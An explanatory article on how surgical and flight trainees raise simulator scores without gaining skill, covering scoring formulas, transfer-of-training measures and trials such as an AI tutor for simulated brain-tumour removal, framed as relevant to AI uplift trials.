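# How trainees exploit simulator scores and pick up simulator-specific habits, and what this means for AI uplift trials

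## How simulators score trainees and how learning carries over to real work

A training simulator reproduces enough of a job for people to practise it without endangering a patient or an aircraft. Airlines have used flight simulators since the 1960s, but before 1970 they still did much of their recurrent training, the competence checks that pilots repeat every six months, in real aircraft. According to Allerton and Lammertse (2023), in *Lessons learnt and lessons missed from flight simulation*, this airborne training cost about ten times as much as simulator training, and a mishandled exercise could be fatal. Surgeons now practise on virtual-reality simulators, moving real handles while they watch computer-drawn instruments cut, clip and sew on a screen.

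The computer that runs the exercise tracks the position of every surgical instrument, or of the aircraft, at every moment, so it can easily calculate a score. Instructors, however, want to know whether the trainee has become a safer surgeon or pilot. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the ability or outcome that matters. A trainee can raise the score without gaining the ability, and can also pick up habits that work only in the simulator. AI uplift trials have a similar problem. They compare people with and without access to an AI system on a task to estimate how much the system adds to what people can do, and the volunteers' scores are also proxies.

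### What the machines record

The da Vinci system is a surgical robot. The surgeon sits at a console and moves hand grips, and the grips drive instruments inside the patient. Its simulator runs on the same console. Liss, Kane and colleagues (2015), in *Virtual reality suturing task as an objective test for robotic experience assessment*, list nine measurements from one exercise, in which the user sews two simulated tubes together:

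- time to finish
- total distance the instruments travel
- collisions between instruments
- the width of the space in which the user moves the grips
- distance the instruments travel out of view
- seconds of excessive force
- missed targets
- dropped objects
- "critical errors", meaning the number of measurements on which the user scored zero

The distance measurement is path length, the total distance an instrument tip travels during the task. *Robot-assisted ex vivo neobladder reconstruction* gives it as the integral of √((dx/dt)² + (dy/dt)² + (dz/dt)²) over time, from start to finish. "Economy of motion" often refers to the same number. Shorter paths score better, on the theory that skilled operators waste less movement. The integral doesn't account for what the tip passes through, so going straight through a blood vessel scores better than going around it unless another measurement penalizes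 the damage.

Flight simulators record airspeed, altitude, position and control movements. On an instrument approach, the pilot follows one radio signal for left and right and another for the angle of descent, while holding a target speed. *From Gaze Allocation to Scan Sequences* turned this into a score by sampling the flight every third of a second, giving each sample up to one point each for lateral tracking, vertical tracking and speed, and averaging all the points. It used tolerances from the US Federal Aviation Administration, which are within 10 knots of the target speed and no more than three-quarters of full needle deflection. Averaging lets strong performance on one measure offset weak performance on another. A pilot with perfect speed and lateral tracking who earns half the vertical points still scores 0.83.

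All of these scores are based on where the aircraft went. *Outcome-only scoring*, which grades the result of a task without looking at how the person reached it, can miss a good deal. For example, two pilots can fly much the same path while one works the controls far harder. *Combining control input with flight path data to evaluate pilot performance* (2008) argues that flight path errors may be too insensitive a measure for large jets, and that examiners may also need data on control movements.

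### From measurements to a pass mark

Combining measures in different units, such as seconds and centimetres, into one score requires someone to choose weights. *Developing cognitive workload and performance evaluation models using functional brain network analysis* (Shadpour, Shafqat and colleagues, 2023) gives the weights for a da Vinci exercise in which users place letters and numbers in matching recesses. Out of roughly 100 points, time, economy of motion, collisions, movement out of view and drops carry 17.54 each, excessive force carries 8.77, and the working space of the hand grips carries 3.51. Time and economy of motion together therefore count four times as much as excessive force. That may be sensible for an exercise with plastic letters, but in living tissue one would want excessive force to count for more than the other two.

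Other simulators report separate scores as well as a total. The arthroscopy (joint keyhole surgery) simulator in *Cadaver versus simulator based arthroscopic training in shoulder surgery* gives a safety score for scratched cartilage and an economy score for path length, so the scores show when a trainee trades one for the other.

A score also needs a threshold, commonly an expert benchmark, which is a target based on the recorded performance of experienced practitioners. Deravi, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *Training benchmarks for the Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery virtual reality tasks*, set such benchmarks for a programme of six exercises. After one warm-up, five surgeons who had each performed more than 250 robotic operations made two recorded attempts at every exercise. To pass, a trainee must match the surgeons' average time and median score. For example, a trainee moving rings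 between towers must finish within 92 seconds and score at least 94 points.

The simulator's total score already included time, but in the team's experience nearly everyone got full marks for it, however slow they were. Adding a separate time limit distinguishes novices from experts better. It also gives trainees a reason to hurry, which the total score mostly did not.

When experts set a benchmark on a simulator, the simulator's faults affect the benchmark. In the knot-tying exercise, four of the ten expert attempts scored zero because the simulated tower tore loose. The median score, 54, became the pass mark. Deravi and colleagues attribute the low scores to the simulated thread, which does not behave like real thread. A trainee who reaches 54 has therefore matched the experts only at handling simulated thread.

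Some of the other exercises were too easy. Three of the 16 medical students met both benchmarks for an exercise on their first attempt. The researchers suspect that instructors who knew the scoring rules had coached them to score well in one of the exercises. They also acknowledge that passing may not fully reflect the skill that robotic surgery requires.

*Assessment of surgical skills on a novel expert-informed immersive virtual reality simulator* (Jacobsen, Ghidinelli and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulator for repairing a broken wrist with a plate and screws. An international panel of surgeons defined its measurements, and the total score is the mean of 31 of them, with negative points for severe errors. The researchers plotted the scores of 12 first-year residents and 11 experienced surgeons and set the pass mark at 34.0, where the two curves crossed. Residents averaged −1.6 and surgeons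 61.9. Every resident scored below the pass mark and every surgeon above it, but the study had only 23 participants, who each did the operation once.

### A worked example

The following simulator is invented. It scores an exercise as

score = 100 − 0.1 × seconds − 5 × errors

A trainee who takes 300 seconds and makes two errors loses 30 points for time and 10 for errors, which leaves 60 of the 100 points. The trainee spends 60 of those seconds on a safety check, such as a last look for bleeding before closing. Skipping the check would cut the time to 240 seconds and, with the same two errors, raise the score to 66. If the pass mark is 65, that changes the result from a fail to a pass.

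The check may prevent errors, each of which loses the trainee 5 points. Skipping it gains 6 points, so skipping raises the average score if it lets through fewer than 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2 extra scored errors per attempt. Most safety checks exist to catch rare events, so they are unlikely to prevent that many errors. If skipping lets through one extra error in every ten attempts, the trainee loses half a point on average and gains six. To make the check worth doing at that rate, the designer would have to deduct more than 60 points for the error.

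Even this assumes that the simulator registers the error. If the program does not simulate bleeding, or the exercise ends before the bleeding starts, the simulator scores no extra errors and the trainee keeps all six points.

*Examining the learning curves in robotic cardiac surgery wet lab simulation training* scored practice on pig hearts by starting with the maximum time allowed, then subtracting the time used and penalties for errors such as gross tissue damage. How much such a formula tempts trainees to cut corners depends on the size of the penalties and on what the graders count.

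Jacobsen and colleagues used two methods to avoid rewarding trainees for skipping steps. They recorded time but left it out of the total score, citing other researchers' warning that trainees can finish sooner by omitting phases of an operation. They also scored every measurement whether or not the trainee had attempted the step, so skipping a step lowers the scores on measurements that depend on it.

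One of the original 32 measurements was the distance from each screw to the fracture lines. Experienced surgeons did worse on it than residents (−681 against −403), and the paper offers two reasons. Residents often placed the plate further towards the hand, which happened to keep the screws clear of the fracture. The simulator also doesn't let users feel a fracture line, and a screw placed in one doesn't loosen the repair. The final score leaves out this measurement, which is reasonable because it ranked the two groups in the wrong order. But a screw in the fracture line now has no mechanical consequence in the simulator and no measurement of its own in the total score.

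### Exploitation, drift and habit

*Score exploitation* is raising a score in ways that do not improve, or that worsen, the skill the score is meant to measure, whether or not the person intends it. A trainee who works out the formula above and skips the safety check is doing it deliberately.

Drift happens without such a plan. A trainee who repeats an exercise fifty times and sees a score after each attempt will tend to keep doing whatever preceded a higher score. If the score tracks skill well, this drift is learning. If not, the trainee ends up with the same habits as the deliberate exploiter, perhaps believing that the faster routine is better. This also counts as exploitation under the definition, but asking trainees about their intentions would not reveal it.

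A *simulator-specific habit* is a learned response that works in the simulator because of how it is built or run, but is wrong or useless in the real task. It can arise even without a score, because students adapt to what the simulator lets them see and feel. Allerton and Lammertse describe virtual-reality dentistry trainers that don't show the student's hands. A dentist's fingers normally hide a sizable part of the view, so the student sees the tooth better than a dentist would, and the task may become too easy. They also warn that if the student feels the drill make contact while the image shows a gap, the training effect on dexterity will be "lost or negative". These are engineers' judgements about design rather than measurements on students.

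The right fix for a habit depends on its cause. For example, better scoring won't correct a habit that trainees formed because the simulator has no assistant. If they have learned that checking loses them points, more realistic graphics won't help.

It can be hard to tell whether someone is exploiting the score or working around a flaw in the simulator. In the knot-tying exercise, the technique most of the surgeons normally used, wrapping the thread twice around the instrument, failed because the simulated thread kept slipping off. The software also sometimes failed to recognize properly formed knots. Deravi and colleagues report that this led experts at times to use "nontraditional strategies to maximize simulator performance". That wording suggests deliberate exploitation, but a surgeon who only wanted to finish the knot would also have needed a workaround. To tell which it was, one would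 have to switch the score off and see whether the surgeons still used these strategies.

### Positive, zero and negative transfer

Transfer of training is the effect of learning in one setting on performance in another. It is positive when simulator practice improves later real work, zero when it makes no difference, and negative when it makes that work worse than it would have been without the practice.

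Aviation has a standard way to put a number on this, the transfer effectiveness ratio, which Yoon (2019) credits to a 1971 proposal by Roscoe:

ratio = (flight hours needed without the simulator − flight hours needed with it) ÷ simulator hours

Allerton and Lammertse give two hypothetical cases. In the first, 5 hours in a simulator replace 2 hours in the air, so the ratio is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. This is a good result when simulator time costs a tenth as much as flying. In the second, a poor simulator, or poor teaching in it, leaves the trainee needing 10 extra hours in the air after 5 simulator hours. The ratio is then −10 ÷ 5 = −2, and the airline would have done better not to use the simulator.

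The −2 case is also an optimistic example of negative transfer, since it assumes that someone notices the fault and the trainee flies extra hours to correct it. A bad habit that only matters in a rare emergency may go unnoticed until the emergency happens. This is the concern with American Airlines Flight 587, whose pilot may have learned such a habit from an unrealistic simulator exercise.

Allerton and Lammertse argue that nobody can reliably predict the ratio from a simulator's design. Measuring it requires training two groups to the same standard, one with simulator time and one without, and counting the hours each needs. Povenmire and Roscoe did this with student pilots at the University of Illinois in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer* (1972). They randomly assigned beginners to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a ground trainer alongside lessons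 in a light aircraft, and recorded how much flight time each student had when they passed the final flight check.

| Trainer hours | Students who passed | Average flight hours to pass | Flight hours saved per trainer hour | Saved per trainer hour since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 of 20 | 45.42 | – | – |
| 3 | 13 of 14 | 40.26 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 9 of 14 | 38.62 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
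| 11 | 10 of 17 | 37.93 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The first three hours in the trainer saved more than five hours in the air, but the last four saved only about 40 minutes in total. At the time, an hour with an instructor cost $16 in the trainer and $22 in the aircraft, so the trainer stopped paying for itself between the fourth and fifth hour. A single ratio for a simulator is therefore incomplete without the number of simulator hours it covers.

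The averages cover only students who passed, and the pass rate ranged from 93 percent in the 3-hour group to 59 percent in the 11-hour group. With groups this small, chance could easily produce that spread. Even a measure of transfer depends on a final test, which is also a proxy. In this study, slower students tended to get their final check when the semester ended, and some were less precise than faster classmates had been. When Povenmire and Roscoe used a performance rating instead, the savings were nearly the same size, but individual students varied so much that the differences between groups were no longer statistically reliable.

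### What would prove score exploitation

Suppose a trainee's simulator score climbs for eleven hours while the later hours save almost no flight time. That pattern would fit exploitation. It would fit ordinary diminishing returns just as well. To prove score exploitation, an investigator has to show that:

1. the score rose;
2. quality that the score leaves out fell or stayed flat;
3. the scoring caused the change.

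Trainees are exploiting a simulator's score if it rises without an increase in their skill. Any simulator log will show whether the score rose. Checking for a change in skill requires a separate measurement, before and after, of something that matters but earns no points, such as torn tissue or completed safety checks, preferably by someone who does not know the scores. Either a flat result or a fall on this measure counts as evidence of exploitation, but a flat result deserves more suspicion because a small study may be unable to detect a change.

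The third point usually requires an experiment. Researchers randomly assign trainees to two groups that use the same simulator for the same number of hours. They show the score to only one group, or score the groups on different things. If the hurried, careless pattern appears only in the group shown a speed score, the scoring produced it. If it appears in both groups, the simulator or the practice schedule is the likelier cause.

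Most simulator studies have other aims and establish only the first point. In *Virtual reality simulation training in laparoscopic surgery*, Sparn, Teixeira and colleagues (2024) tested 18 trainees on three keyhole-surgery simulators at a training course. Between the entry and exit tests, the median path length fell from 830 to 463 centimetres and the median time from 305 to 167 seconds. The trainees may well have become better surgeons, but the study can't show it, because the exit test repeated the entry exercises, there was no untrained group, and the team compared only time and path length. Sparn and colleagues note that a person can do a task quickly but badly, and that path length has the same weakness.

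Scores also rise as people become familiar with an exercise. Liss and colleagues had 38 people do the tube-sewing exercise twice in one sitting, with each attempt taking about five minutes. The average score rose from 54 to 63, and the surgical residents' average rose from 45 to 63. Scores on the first attempt correlated with the number of robotic operations a person had performed (0.47). On the second attempt the correlation was 0.20, too weak to distinguish from chance in a group that size. People had learned the exercise, since five minutes is too short to become a better surgeon, and they could have improved this way without gaming the score. Liss and colleagues claim only that the test measures basic use of the console, which leaves open whether people with high scores operate well.

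The knot-tying paper comes closer to showing exploitation than either study, since it records experts changing their technique to suit the simulator. The report is credible but falls well short of proof, because it gives no count of how often this happened, no measure of the quality of the resulting knots, and no comparison of surgeons working with and without a score.

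## Novices who became faster but not more precise

Few simulator studies measure anything that the score leaves out. In *Getting nowhere fast*, Batmaz, de Mathelin and Dresp-Langley (2016) recorded both speed and precision as four beginners learned to move an object while watching their hands on a screen. Keyhole surgeons work this way because they can see their instruments only through a camera.

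### The pick-and-place task

The volunteers were two men, aged 25 and 27, and two women, aged 25 and 55. None had experience of keyhole surgery or similar work. They picked up a 3-centimetre foam cube, placed it on each of five grey squares on a Lego board in a fixed order, and returned it to the start. The squares were 4.5 centimetres wide, with Lego pieces between them to make the task harder. The instructions were to place the cube on the centre of each square "as precisely as possible and as swiftly as possible".

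The volunteers saw the board directly through a window, on a monitor through a fisheye camera, or on the monitor after software had corrected the fisheye distortion. They held the cube with either their fingers or barbecue tongs, and worked with or without a surgical glove. Each person completed ten rounds of each of the 12 combinations in every session, for a total of 960 rounds over eight sessions.

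A computer timed each round from the moment the volunteer picked up the cube until it was back at the start. It measured precision by counting the pixels of the cube's blue top that lay outside the central 3 centimetres of each square, so a lower count is better. Volunteers who dropped the cube or went in the wrong order had to start the round again, and the data include only completed rounds. Such mistakes were rare here, but discarding failed attempts on a surgical simulator would leave important errors out of the data.

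Working from the screen was slower and less precise than working with a direct view. Rounds averaged 5.3 seconds and 636 off-centre pixels with a direct view, 8.4 seconds and 995 pixels with the corrected image, and 8.7 seconds and 886 pixels with the fisheye image.

Averaged over all four people, the training seems to have worked. Between the first and last sessions, the average time fell from 9.5 to 6.6 seconds and the off-centre count fell from 900 to 745. But the individual learning curves look very different from one another:

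- Participant 1 started as the slowest and most precise. She became both faster and more precise, and by the end she was about as fast as participant 2 had been at the beginning.
- Participant 2 became faster, but her precision on the screen got worse.
- Participant 3 improved his precision early, lost it as he sped up, and regained some in the last sessions, when his times had stopped falling.
- Participant 4 was the fastest from the start and kept getting faster, while his precision went up and down without improving. He asked for twelve more sessions. After twenty in total he was faster still, but no more precise on the screen to any noticeable degree.

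Each participant's progress can also be tracked by the difference between their off-centre pixel counts with the corrected image and with the direct view. From the first session to the eighth, this difference shrank from 611 pixels to 81 for participant 1, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and from 388 to 281 for participant 4. It grew from 764 to 890 for participant 2 and from 67 to 645 for participant 3. The paper's abstract counts only one person as reliably more precise on the screen, while its results section counts two, including participant 3. The increase in his difference fits the abstract better, although the difference can also grow because someone improves faster with the direct view.

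### How a time score would rank the four

| Participant | Average time (seconds) | Average off-centre pixels | Rank by time | Rank by precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.17 | 503 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.17 | 1,065 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 6.03 | 938 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5.53 | 950 | 1 | 3 |

An instructor who had only the times would rank participant 4 first and participant 1 last, although participant 4's off-centre count is nearly twice participant 1's. With a pass mark of 7 seconds, participants 3 and 4 would pass and participant 1 would fail.

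Looking at the whole learning curve instead of the average doesn't help. Participant 4's times fell steadily, became more consistent, and then levelled off, as an instructor would expect from someone who has mastered a task. The instructor would probably let him move on and tell participant 1 to speed up.

Adding precision to the score fixes the ranking only if precision is weighted heavily enough. Participant 4 was 4.64 seconds faster than participant 1 but had 447 more off-centre pixels. If the score adds a time penalty for imprecision, participant 1 ranks ahead only when the penalty is more than about 1.04 seconds per 100 off-centre pixels.

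Batmaz and colleagues conclude that novices compromise their precision when they start by going as fast as they can. Four people are too few to establish this about novices in general, although the 960 rounds per person make the measurements of these four reliable. Participant 2 was slower and less precise than both men, so the conclusion depends mostly on participant 1, who may have been more careful or dexterous to begin with.

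### Did the scoring cause it?

Participant 4 became faster but not more precise, which a score based only on time would not have shown. Scoring can't have caused this pattern, because the volunteers saw no results until training ended. Batmaz and colleagues think the volunteers differed because they set themselves different goals. When trainees on other simulators become faster but not more precise, that is therefore weaker evidence that the simulator's score caused it, since novices can do the same without seeing their scores.

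Other researchers randomly assigned the goal or the feedback. Cook, Gas and colleagues, in *Speed and quality goals in procedural skills learning*, had 80 secondary school students tie off a simulated blood vessel eight times. After the fourth attempt, they randomly assigned each student a goal of either speed or quality. On the last attempt the speed group was 18 percent faster, so a goal given once can change how fast novices work. This difference in speed does not show whether quality suffered.

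Horeman (2014), in *Force-Based assessment of Tissue handling skills*, varied the feedback trainees received and measured how hard they pulled and pushed, because long instruments make it difficult to feel the force on tissue. He and his colleagues randomly assigned 25 medical students to two groups, who practised hooking together stretchy silicone strips six times. One group saw a running clock that was green up to the experts' average time, then orange, then red once they passed the average time for people of intermediate skill. The other group saw an arrow that grew and changed colour with the force they applied.

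Both groups then did a different task without feedback, passing a silicone thread through two holes in a flap. Done correctly, this takes almost no force. The group that had trained with the arrow used less force on three measures (p = 0.039, 0.041 and 0.009). *Tool-tissue forces in surgery* (Golahmadi, Khan and colleagues, 2021), a review of force measurements, gives average forces for this trial of 0.79 newtons with time feedback and 0.51 with force feedback. Both groups had also reduced their times and path lengths in training, so attending to force didn't stop students from getting faster.

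Because students were assigned at random, the difference in feedback is the most likely cause of the difference in force. But the trial was small, and two of the three results could easily have occurred by chance, given how many measures were compared. It also had no group without feedback, so the clock may have made students rougher, or the arrow may have made them gentler while the clock had no effect. The clock group's maximum force fell during training, which is some evidence against the clock having made them rougher.

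Rodrigues (2014), in *Towards safety in minimally invasive surgery*, reports a larger trial that did include a group without force feedback. She and her colleagues randomly assigned 72 medical students to see a force arrow while they sewed, to see a graph of their forces after each attempt, or to get no information about force. Each student sewed eight stitches, the first and last without feedback. These are the results for the knot-tying part of the stitch:

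| Group | Time, first to last stitch (seconds) | Average force (newtons) | Maximum force (newtons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow during the task | 298 to 218 | 0.60 to 0.36 | 3.76 to 1.96 |
| Graph afterwards | 328 to 234 | 0.57 to 0.41 | 3.92 to 2.59 |
| No force feedback | 270 to 210 | 0.56 to 0.58 | 3.56 to 3.32 |

The students without force feedback became 22 percent faster but did not use less force. This group of 24 showed the same pattern as participant 4, again without a time score to chase. The evidence that feedback helped is more mixed than the table suggests. The groups did not differ consistently during the six stitches when the feedback was on, and at the end they did not differ in the force they used to drive the needle. Every group's average maximum force while driving the needle was still above 5 newtons, well over the researchers' limit of 3.5 newtons.

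The two trials suggest that students fail to learn gentle handling mainly because nobody shows them how much force they are using. Showing them a clock doesn't correct this, but it may not cause it either. Neither trial compared students who saw a clock with students who saw nothing.

Another trial, described on the registry site MedPath, varied the training targets. Researchers randomly assigned 42 novices to practise keyhole suturing until they matched experts on speed, on motion (path length and smoothness), or on both, and then tested them in an operating room. Every group also had to finish without errors, so the trial can't show what a speed target does by itself.

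### Experienced surgeons who scored worse than novices

People who are good at the real job can also score worse than novices on a simulator measure. In *Training benchmarks based on validated composite scores for the RobotiX robot-assisted surgery* (2020), Leijte, Claassen and colleagues tested 27 novices, 21 people with experience of ordinary keyhole surgery and 13 with experience of robotic surgery. In one exercise on the RobotiX, a robotic-surgery simulator, participants freed a blood vessel from fat, sealed it at two points and cut between them. Those experienced in robotic surgery finished in 147 seconds on average, against 265 for the novices. But they moved their instruments an average of 19 millimetres out of view, while the other two groups averaged zero.

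Leijte and colleagues think the experienced group was more aware of where the instruments were, reacted instinctively when one left the view, and paid no attention to this measurement. They add that simulators penalize the slightest error and so may teach more caution than surgeons need in real operations. If they are right, a novice with a perfect score has learned what the simulator rewards, and the measure misses a skill that experienced surgeons have.

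The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it. Everyone did the exercise once, and no one in the robotics group had trained on this simulator. Some participants had trouble adjusting its viewer, and the researchers attribute the robotics group's low ratings of the grips to differences from the da Vinci. The standard deviation in the robotics group was 24 millimetres, larger than the average, so a few people may account for most of the distance. In the other exercise, which involved touching a ball inside a glass sphere, the groups did not differ reliably on this measure. Leijte and colleagues call for a study with repeated attempts. Without one, it would be unwise to conclude that moving instruments out of view is harmless, since a surgeon can injure tissue the camera doesn't show.

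The team then built a total score from the measurements on which the robotics group did significantly better than novices. For the vessel exercise, only total time and the number of right-hand movements qualified. Damage to the vessel did not, because both groups averaged 0.2 injuries. The resulting score separates the groups to some extent, although the researchers calculated that 39 percent of novices would pass. It rewards speed but does not measure whether the trainee cut the vessel safely. Choosing measurements by how well they separate experts from novices can therefore unintentionally remove safety from a score.

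Leijte and colleagues are also wary of strict time limits. In the glass-sphere exercise, they used experts' times to set a target of 78 seconds, which no novice met. An earlier study had set the target at 105 seconds. They suggest the slower target may be better for assessing trainees, because people told to finish faster are likely to take less care.

### Pairing time with errors or force

Fahl, Duvivier and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practice in developing motor skills*, reviewed seven studies of whether surgical novices learn more on simulators when they spread their practice over several sessions. They concluded that spreading it out helps, and that daily practice seems to work best. But they warn that completion time is inadequate on its own, because trainees can work "quick and dirty", with messy tool handling that it doesn't measure. They recommend using time alongside measures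 such as the number of errors or excessive force.

The warning applies to some of the review's own evidence. In two of its seven studies, "better" means only faster. One compared practice schedules for 30 novices using completion time alone. In the other, with 20 students, those who spread their practice over three days were 18.7 percent faster a week later than those who practiced in a single day, but the groups did not differ reliably in collisions or path length.

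Recording errors or force alongside time would have exposed the problem in the knot-tying trial, where times improved and forces did not. But if the simulator adds all the measures into one total, a trainee can still offset rough handling with speed, as the pixel calculation shows. Separate pass marks for time and force prevent that, provided the second measure is a good one. A poor measure can let most novices pass, as on the RobotiX, where 96 percent of them met the out-of-view target set from the experienced group's results.

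Batmaz and colleagues also recommend telling trainees to put accuracy first, introducing time limits only after a trainee has reached the required precision, and then tightening them gradually. Their experiment didn't test this sequence, but Horeman's results are mildly encouraging, since the students who watched the force arrow became faster without a clock.

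## Medical students coached by an AI tutor on four measurements

In the force-feedback trials, students handled tissue more gently once they could see how hard they were pulling. The Virtual Operative Assistant extends this kind of feedback to a whole operation. After each simulated brain-tumour removal, the program compares the trainee's measurements with those of more skilled operators and gives advice. Researchers at McGill University built it, tested it on medical students, and then looked at measurements that the advice did not cover. Coached students damaged less healthy brain than uncoached students, but they also moved more slowly and removed tumour at a lower rate.

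### How the program chose what to teach

The students performed the operation on NeuroVR, a simulator whose handles let them feel the tissue. They held an aspirator in their dominant hand to remove tissue, and bipolar forceps in the other to lift the membrane over the tumour and seal bleeding vessels. Their aim was to remove all of the tumour with as little bleeding and damage to healthy brain as possible.

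To build the tutor, Mirchi, Bissonnette and colleagues (*The Virtual Operative Assistant*, 2020) recorded 50 people doing the operation: 28 neurosurgeons, fellows and senior residents, whom they labelled skilled, and 22 junior residents and medical students, whom they labelled novices. They calculated 270 measurements from the recordings. An algorithm then added and removed measurements one at a time to find the set that best predicted each person's group, and four remained. A support vector machine, a program that learns a boundary between labelled groups, gave each of the four a weight.

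| Measurement | Teaching step | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum force with the forceps | 1, safety | −0.60 |
| Rate of bleeding | 1, safety | −0.51 |
| Average distance between the two instrument tips | 2, movement | −1.49 |
| Average acceleration of the forceps | 2, movement | −0.27 |

The program converts each measurement into standard deviations above or below the average for the 50 people, multiplies it by its weight, and adds the results and a constant. A positive total means "skilled". The researchers classified each person using a model trained on the other 49, and 46 of the 50 classifications were correct. The other four were novices labelled skilled.

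Every weight is negative, so a lower value on any of the four measurements gives a better score. None of them measures how much tumour the student has removed. Going by the formula, a student who held the instruments close together and barely touched the brain would score very well. The measurements identified skilled operators among people who were all trying to remove the tumour, but they may work less well among students who are trying to improve their own measurements.

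In this weighted total, a student who keeps the instruments one standard deviation closer together than average offsets about 2.5 standard deviations of excess force. Mirchi and colleagues saw this problem and required students to pass each measurement separately. The algorithm ranked the distance between the instruments as most important, but the neurosurgeons they consulted wanted safety taught first, so students had to pass on force and bleeding before moving on to the movement measurements.

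After each attempt, a screen shows whether the student is in the red or green zone on each measurement, and the student gets spoken advice and a video of a skilled operator. The boundary between the zones is the average of all 50 people. The tutor doesn't warn students who are far below it, so a student who presses more lightly than any surgeon still sees green.

Mirchi and colleagues themselves ask whether such a system makes people more skilled or only shows them how to "cheat" the algorithm, and they call for studies of whether the training carries over to real operations.

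### Better scores after five attempts

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction* (Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2022) tested the tutor on 70 medical students with no surgical experience. Each student did five practice operations of up to five minutes, with five-minute breaks between them. The researchers randomly assigned 23 students to spend the breaks with the tutor and 24 to get feedback from a senior resident who had watched remotely. The control group of 23 got no feedback and used the breaks to reflect and set their own goals. Everyone then did a longer, more realistic operation.

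All 23 coached students passed the safety step, and 14 also passed the movement step. The coached group did better than both other groups on force, instrument distance and acceleration. Bleeding varied so much between students that the groups did not differ reliably on this measure.

The main outcome was an "expertise score" from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert). A second AI program, the Intelligent Continuous Expertise Monitoring System (ICEMS), calculates it five times a second from 16 measurements. The coached group's average rose from −0.57 to 0.14 over the five attempts, while the other two groups stayed close to −0.6. But the tutor coached students on four of the 16 measurements, so their progress on those four directly affected the score.

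Experts who did not know which group a student was in also rated videos of the final operation, using a standard form with six categories. They rated the remotely instructed students higher than the controls for respect for tissue, economy of movement and instrument handling. These students' expertise scores did not improve. The researchers suggest that the score may not measure things such as a well-organized plan for removing the tumour. The remote instructors had taught from the rating form, so it isn't a neutral measure either.

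The coached students' overall ratings did not differ reliably from those of either other group. The tutor still saved about 53 hours of expert time over 13 weeks, which would be a good reason to use it if its side effects are acceptable.

### Gentler and slower

*AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies* (Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2023) examines the side effects. This secondary analysis compared the first and fifth practice operations of the 23 coached students and the 23 controls. Fourteen neurosurgeons who had done the same operation provided the expert benchmark. The researchers excluded 90 measurements taken while users were suctioning blood, leaving 180.

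Among the coached students, 62 measurements changed reliably between the first and fifth attempts. Ten of these also changed among the controls, and the paper counts the other 52 as unintended changes.

The simulator records the operation every 20 milliseconds, and the paper gives rates per 20-millisecond step. For example, the coached students' dominant hand was slower than the controls' by 0.13 millimetres per step, or 6.5 millimetres per second, which is nearly half the neurosurgeons' average speed of 13.5. The table converts the other rates to per-second figures, except for the change in force, which stays per step.

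| Measurement | Coached students compared with controls, fifth attempt | Neurosurgeons' average |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy tissue removed (mm³ per minute) | 0.21 lower | 0.28 |
| Maximum divergence of the instruments (mm) | 5.0 lower | 5.1 |
| Maximum change in forceps force (newtons per step) | 0.11 lower | 0.24 |
| Speed of the dominant hand (mm per second) | 6.5 lower | 13.5 |
| Acceleration of the dominant hand (mm per second²) | 56 lower | 159 |
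| Tumour removed (mm³ per minute) | 0.15 lower | 0.45 |

The first three rows show gains. The coached students reached the neurosurgeons' benchmark for damage to healthy tissue. Their force also became steadier than the neurosurgeons' own, so even this gain may have gone further than it needed to.

The last three rows show losses that moved the students away from the expert benchmarks. The difference in tumour removal rate is about a third of the neurosurgeons' average. Much of it arose because the controls removed tumour faster on their fifth attempt than on their first, while the coached students' rate did not reliably rise.

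The controls also damaged more healthy tissue on their fifth attempt than on their first. Like some of the novices who moved foam cubes, they became faster without becoming more careful, even though nobody had shown them a score. The tutor seems to have prevented this in the students it coached, but also to have slowed them down.

### How solid are the losses?

Fazlollahi and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests they ran. At the usual threshold of 0.05, 180 tests would produce about 9 false positives if nothing had changed. Fifty-two is far more than that, so chance can't explain all of them. But the count exaggerates how much changed, because many of the measurements overlap, with half covering the whole operation and half covering only the time spent removing tumour.

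The individual differences need a stricter significance threshold of about 0.0003 (0.05 divided by 180). The p-values estimated from the published confidence intervals are far below this for hand speed, about 0.0002 for tumour removal and about 0.0009 for damage to healthy tissue, so only the first two differences pass. This correction is too harsh for overlapping measurements, so it is no reason to dismiss the safety gain, but the losses are at least as well supported as this main benefit.

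The expert ratings seem to show the opposite. In the 2022 trial, the blinded experts rated the coached students 1.35 points higher than the controls for economy of movement, on a seven-point scale. The 2023 paper takes this as a sign that individual measurements do not capture how the parts of a performance fit together.

The two results can be reconciled more simply. The experts rated the sixth operation, which was longer and more realistic, while the slow hand movements were measured in the fifth. Both results can also be correct if the students moved slowly but wasted little movement. The rating is good evidence that the coached students did not look clumsy, but it provides little evidence of whether they removed enough tumour.

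The study also does not show whether the safety gain came from better technique or from removing less tissue overall. A student who removes tissue slowly will remove less healthy tissue per minute as well as less tumour. The ratio of healthy tissue to tumour removed would help to separate the two explanations, but the paper does not report it.

### Exploitation or drift?

Of the cases so far, this one comes closest to meeting the three-part test for exploitation. The coached students' scores rose, but they did worse than the controls on tumour removal, which earned no points. Because the researchers had assigned students at random, the coaching is the most likely cause.

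However, the coached students saw their measurements, heard advice and watched videos, and the study can't show which of these slowed them down. The videos are an unlikely cause, since they included demonstrations by competent operators. The researchers suggest that training the non-dominant hand may have changed how the brain controls the dominant one, but they did not test this. A simpler explanation is that a student who must keep two instruments close together and accelerate one of them gently has to slow the other one too.

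Fazlollahi and colleagues also point out that the advice went in only one direction. A student who hears "less force" or "less acceleration" after every attempt is likely to keep reducing it throughout the operation, rather than only at the moments that needed correcting. This fits the negative weights and is probably the best explanation for why the students overshot the experts' values on some measurements.

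The coached students seem more likely to have drifted into this behaviour than to have deliberately gamed the score. They could see what the tutor measured, so they could have worked out that doing less would help. But nobody asked them what they were trying to do, and following the advice in good faith would have produced the same behaviour. They also damaged less healthy tissue, although this earned no points. Students who had only learned to raise their scores would be less likely to improve in this way.

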